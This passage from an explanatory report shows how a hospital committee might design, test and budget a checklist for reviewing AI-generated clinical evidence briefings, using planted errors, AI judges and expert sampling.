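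*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's context and intended action. The old list covers only the first. None of the three can reveal a study that the briefing leaves out, so omissions need a separate item. The committee ends up with six items, each covering one defect. For each item, the reviewer answers yes, no or cannot judge, and records the evidence.

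1. Does the study cited for the main recommendation exist? *Record its entry in a medical database.*
2. Did that study compare similar patients with and without the treatment? *Copy the passage that describes the groups.*
3. Did it find the benefit the briefing claims, in the same direction and of about the same size? *Copy the result and its margin of error.*
4. Were its patients like those the hospital would treat? *Copy the conditions for entering the study.*
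5. Does the briefing take account of the largest trial of the treatment? *Record the search, its date and the trial's name.*
6. Does the briefing report the most frequent serious harm? *Copy the figure from the study's table of side effects.*

The wound-dressing briefing fails item 2, because the passage about the wards gives the difference in nurse numbers.

### Testing and revising the items

Editors can base the planted errors on published mistakes. *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments* describes AI summaries of a first treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. The summaries left out PERSEUS, a key trial of that treatment, and included CASTOR, whose patients had relapsed after other treatment. An editor can make the same errors in a sound briefing, using the omission to test item 5 and the wrong inclusion to test item 4.

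Each item then goes through the paired test, in which one set of copies has the defect and another only looks suspicious. Suppose item 5 read "Does the briefing cover the relevant literature?" In the first set, the editor replaces the largest trial with a smaller study, so the total stays at 20 references. In the second, the editor keeps the trial and cuts eight minor references. The reviewer passes 19 of the 20 copies without the trial and fails 9 of the 20 with the shorter list. The original wording evidently led the reviewer to count references, so the committee rewrites the item to require the reviewer to run a search and name a trial.

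To measure the rates, the hospital plants 20 errors of each kind and also runs the items on 100 unaltered briefings that an expert has confirmed are sound. Confirming them is slow but necessary, because an unaltered briefing may already contain errors, and the hospital would then count a correct rejection as a false one. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in about 60% of the claims in a long report. Their human-reviewed labels show that sources supported only 18% of the claims, so about half of the claims they had left alone must also have lacked support.

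Suppose the committee also tried "Are all the cited studies less than five years old?", and it caught 2 of 20 outdated claims but rejected 30 of the 100 sound briefings. An old trial is often still the best one, so the committee drops the item. The harm item began as "Does the briefing discuss safety?" and caught none of its 20 planted omissions, because every briefing has a paragraph on safety. The present wording catches 10, which is still poor, but the committee keeps the item because nothing else on the list would catch those errors.

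### Choosing the reviewer

Choosing a reviewer includes deciding what the reviewer sees. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested whether models could find 13 contradictions that a person had noticed in papers on microbes and cancer. Given whole papers, no model found more than one. Given only the relevant text or figures, GPT-5 found 12. Somebody had already located that material, which is a large part of the work. The new checklist items help with some of that search by directing the reviewer to the description of the groups or the table of side effects.

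Asking about one study at a time also seems to help. One of Knauer and colleagues' tools got 99.2% of the details right when they asked it about 80 studies one at a time, but only 16 of 26 study results right when it drafted the guideline update. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure this effect alone.

A more expensive AI judge is not necessarily better. Leung and colleagues had eight models judge 624 pairs of claims and sources, and the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. The models' accuracy scores on whether the source supported the claim were too close to separate statistically. The models rejected roughly 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the crude ones. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims, and the cheapest model rejected the most. These results come from one deliberately misleading document,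 so the hospital should compare candidate judges on its own briefings.

When a judge often rejects supported claims, that is a good reason to ask it about the main claim only. If it wrongly rejects 18% of supported claims, independently of each other, a briefing with 20 sound citations has a 0.82²⁰, or about 2%, chance of passing with no false alarms. When it checks only the main claim, 82% of sound briefings will pass.

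The committee therefore divides the work. A program runs item 1. An AI judge with the full text of the cited study answers items 2, 3, 4 and 6. For item 5, an AI agent searches with the hospital's library login, and a librarian picks the largest relevant trial because Al Kalbani and colleagues found AI tools bad at judging relevance. Three tools given all 102 articles classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions. Whenever the judge answers "no" or "cannot judge", an expert opens the study and decides. If the expert can't decide, the briefing doesn't pass.

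Published figures give only a rough idea of the budget. Knauer and colleagues also had two models check 28 finished guidelines for errors. Each guideline cost less than $0.50 to check, and people then spent 10 to 15 minutes verifying the warnings. The check found real problems, including a mistake in a formula for classifying leukaemia patients by risk, but nobody measured how many errors it missed. Checking AI answers against outside sources can take longer. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the answers took 10 to 60 minutes per review.

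### The sample and the retest

The expert keeps reading a random sample of the briefings that pass, because the items can miss defects and the list can't include defects nobody has thought of. If 2.4% of passed briefings are defective and the expert recognises 75% of those, the expert will find at least one defective briefing in a monthly sample of 79 in about three months out of four. The committee should therefore expect some defects and decide beforehand how many it will tolerate. For each defect, the expert notes which item should have caught it. If no item covers the defect, the committee can consider adding one.

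The committee also sets a date for repeating the tests, such as six months ahead, and lists the events that bring it forward:

- The supplier changes the AI system, or starts training it on the verdicts.
- The hospital changes the judge, the wording of an item or its library subscriptions.
- Briefings begin to cover a new kind of treatment.
- The share of briefings that the judge flags moves well outside its usual range.

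One of Al Kalbani and colleagues' tools got 15 articles without library subscriptions and 79 with them. If the hospital's login expired, item 5 could stop working without any change to the checklist.

### The finished list

All the figures in this table are invented. Each item's detection rate covers only the kind of planted error that item is meant to catch, and both the detection and false rejection rates include the expert's decision. Costs are averages over all briefings, assuming a third of them need 12 minutes of an expert's or librarian's time.

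| Item | Target property | Planted error | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Cost per briefing |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1. Reference | The main study exists | An invented study replaces the real one | 100% | 0% | $0.01 |
| 2. Comparison | The study can show that the treatment works | A study of unlike groups replaces a fair trial, with the claim unchanged | 85% | 2% | $0.10 and 1 minute |
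| 3. Result | The benefit is as the briefing claims | "Did not reduce" becomes "reduced" throughout | 90% | 1% | $0.10 and 0.5 minutes |
| 4. Patients | The benefit applies to the hospital's patients | A trial of relapsed patients supports a first treatment | 80% | 1% | $0.05 and 0.5 minutes |
| 5. Largest trial | The recommendation reflects the main evidence | A smaller study replaces the largest trial | 70% | 3% | $0.30 and 1.5 minutes |
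| 6. Harm | The committee knows the main danger | The most frequent serious harm is missing | 50% | 1% | $0.10 and 0.5 minutes |
| **Whole list** | | | **80%** | **8%** | **$0.66 and 4 minutes** |

The 80% depends on how common each defect is. It is based on the assumption that 10, 60, 50, 20, 40 and 20 of the month's 200 defective briefings have the six kinds of defect, in the order of the table. The items then catch 10 + 51 + 45 + 16 + 28 + 10 = 160 of them. The 8% is based on the assumption that no sound briefing fails two items.

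With only 20 planted errors per item, each item's detection rate is a rough estimate. Item 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90%.

Running the checklist on all 2,000 briefings would cost about $1,300 a month and take 133 hours of skilled time, most of a full-time job. The hospital could instead run it on the 400 briefings that are most serious or recommend a change of treatment, which would take 27 hours, and check random samples of the 1,600 routine ones.

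### The old list and the new one

Little of the old list survives as a reason to reject a briefing.

| Old item | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Every paragraph has a citation | Dropped, since the new list looks at the study behind the main recommendation |
| The links open | A program looks up the main study in a database, so a paywall no longer causes a rejection |
| References follow house format | A program corrects the format and reports a missing year or journal |
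| Length is within limits | The AI system shortens the briefing before review |
| A limitations section exists | Items 2 and 4 ask about the limitations that matter most |
| No banned phrases occur | A program marks them for the editor |
| The tone is neutral | Dropped |
| A second model gives at least 8 out of 10 | The judge answers separate questions with the study in front of it |

Suppose the hospital also measures the old list and finds that it catches 15% of defective briefings and rejects 20% of sound ones. It might reject sound briefings more often than defective ones because careful work often cites paywalled trials, which fail the link test. The next table applies these invented rates to a month with 200 defective briefings and 1,800 sound ones.

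| | Defective briefings passed | Sound briefings rejected | Total passed | Defective share of those passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No check | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 10.0% |
| Old list | 170 | 360 | 1,610 | 10.6% |
| New list | 40 | 144 | 1,696 | 2.4% |

Briefings approved using the old list are slightly more likely to be defective than unchecked briefings. By Bayes' rule, this happens whenever a check rejects a larger share of sound outputs than of defective ones. The old list also rejects 12 sound briefings for every defective one it catches, compared with 0.9 for the new list.

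In the new list, item 5 performs worst by this measure, rejecting 54 sound briefings to catch 28 defective ones. Removing it would save nearly two-fifths of the skilled time, but 68 defective briefings would pass instead of 40, and 3.8% of approved briefings would be defective. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missing trial usually does.

The 2.4% may also be too low, because it is based on planted errors. If the new list caught only 60% of real defects, 4.6% of the approved briefings would be defective, which is still less than half the rate under the old list.

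### What cheap checks are good for

A program can check 2,000 briefings in minutes and applies the same rule every time. It is often better than a person at finding the faults it can detect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an 83-line link checker. When three models could use it to correct their own answers, dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and the other two ended with similar rates. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, but 89% of a sample of these were either live or blocked to programs, so a link with an unclear result should get a second look instead of being rejected.

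Programs can also check quotations, which usefully supplements the new items. Al Kalbani and colleagues used a script to look up about 300 quotations that three AI tools had taken from articles. Two tools had copied every quotation word for word, but the third had altered 7 of its 101. A reviewer could easily overlook such changes.

A quick first stage saves work if running it and dealing with its mistakes takes less time than the faulty outputs would otherwise take up in the second stage. Suppose 300 briefings a month give the main study without a year or journal, and the expert or librarian loses ten minutes looking for each study. A program that sends these briefings back to the AI system to be completed saves 50 hours a month. But if a checklist item rejects 360 sound briefings over commas and paywalls, and each takes five minutes to correct and resubmit, the hospital loses 30 hours and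 the briefings are no more accurate.

Passing the first stage is weak evidence that a briefing is free of the defects that stage can't detect. If item 1 removes all 10 briefings with invented studies, 190 of the remaining 1,990 are still defective, which is 9.5% instead of 10%. One of the two tools with perfect quotations in Al Kalbani and colleagues' test also misjudged the importance of 79% of the passing mentions. A committee that skipped the second stage for briefings with clean references and exact quotations would skip it for nearly all of them.

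Automatic correction can introduce new errors. For example, an AI system replacing a dead link may choose a live page on the topic that doesn't support the claim. The second stage should therefore run after all corrections, on the version that the committee will read.

### With only one afternoon

A small team can't build all this in four hours, but it can find out whether its current checklist catches the worst kind of error. It should start with outputs that have already passed it.

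The team draws eight of them at random and, for each, opens the source behind its most important claim. At 20 minutes each, this takes two hours and 40 minutes. If one output in ten is defective, the team has a 57% chance of finding at least one. The team then takes five of the sound outputs, reverses the main claim wherever it occurs, and runs the existing checklist on the altered copies without telling the reviewer. If all five pass, the checklist is very unlikely to be a good safeguard, because one that caught half of such errors would miss all five only 3% of the time.

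That leaves about half an hour to write one new item. The item should cover the most harmful defect the team found, or the reversed claim if the team found none, and require the reviewer to copy the relevant passage from the source. The team can use it the next day on the outputs where a mistake would do the most damage. The team shouldn't conclude from eight sound outputs that the rest are fine, because up to 31% of the rest could still be defective.
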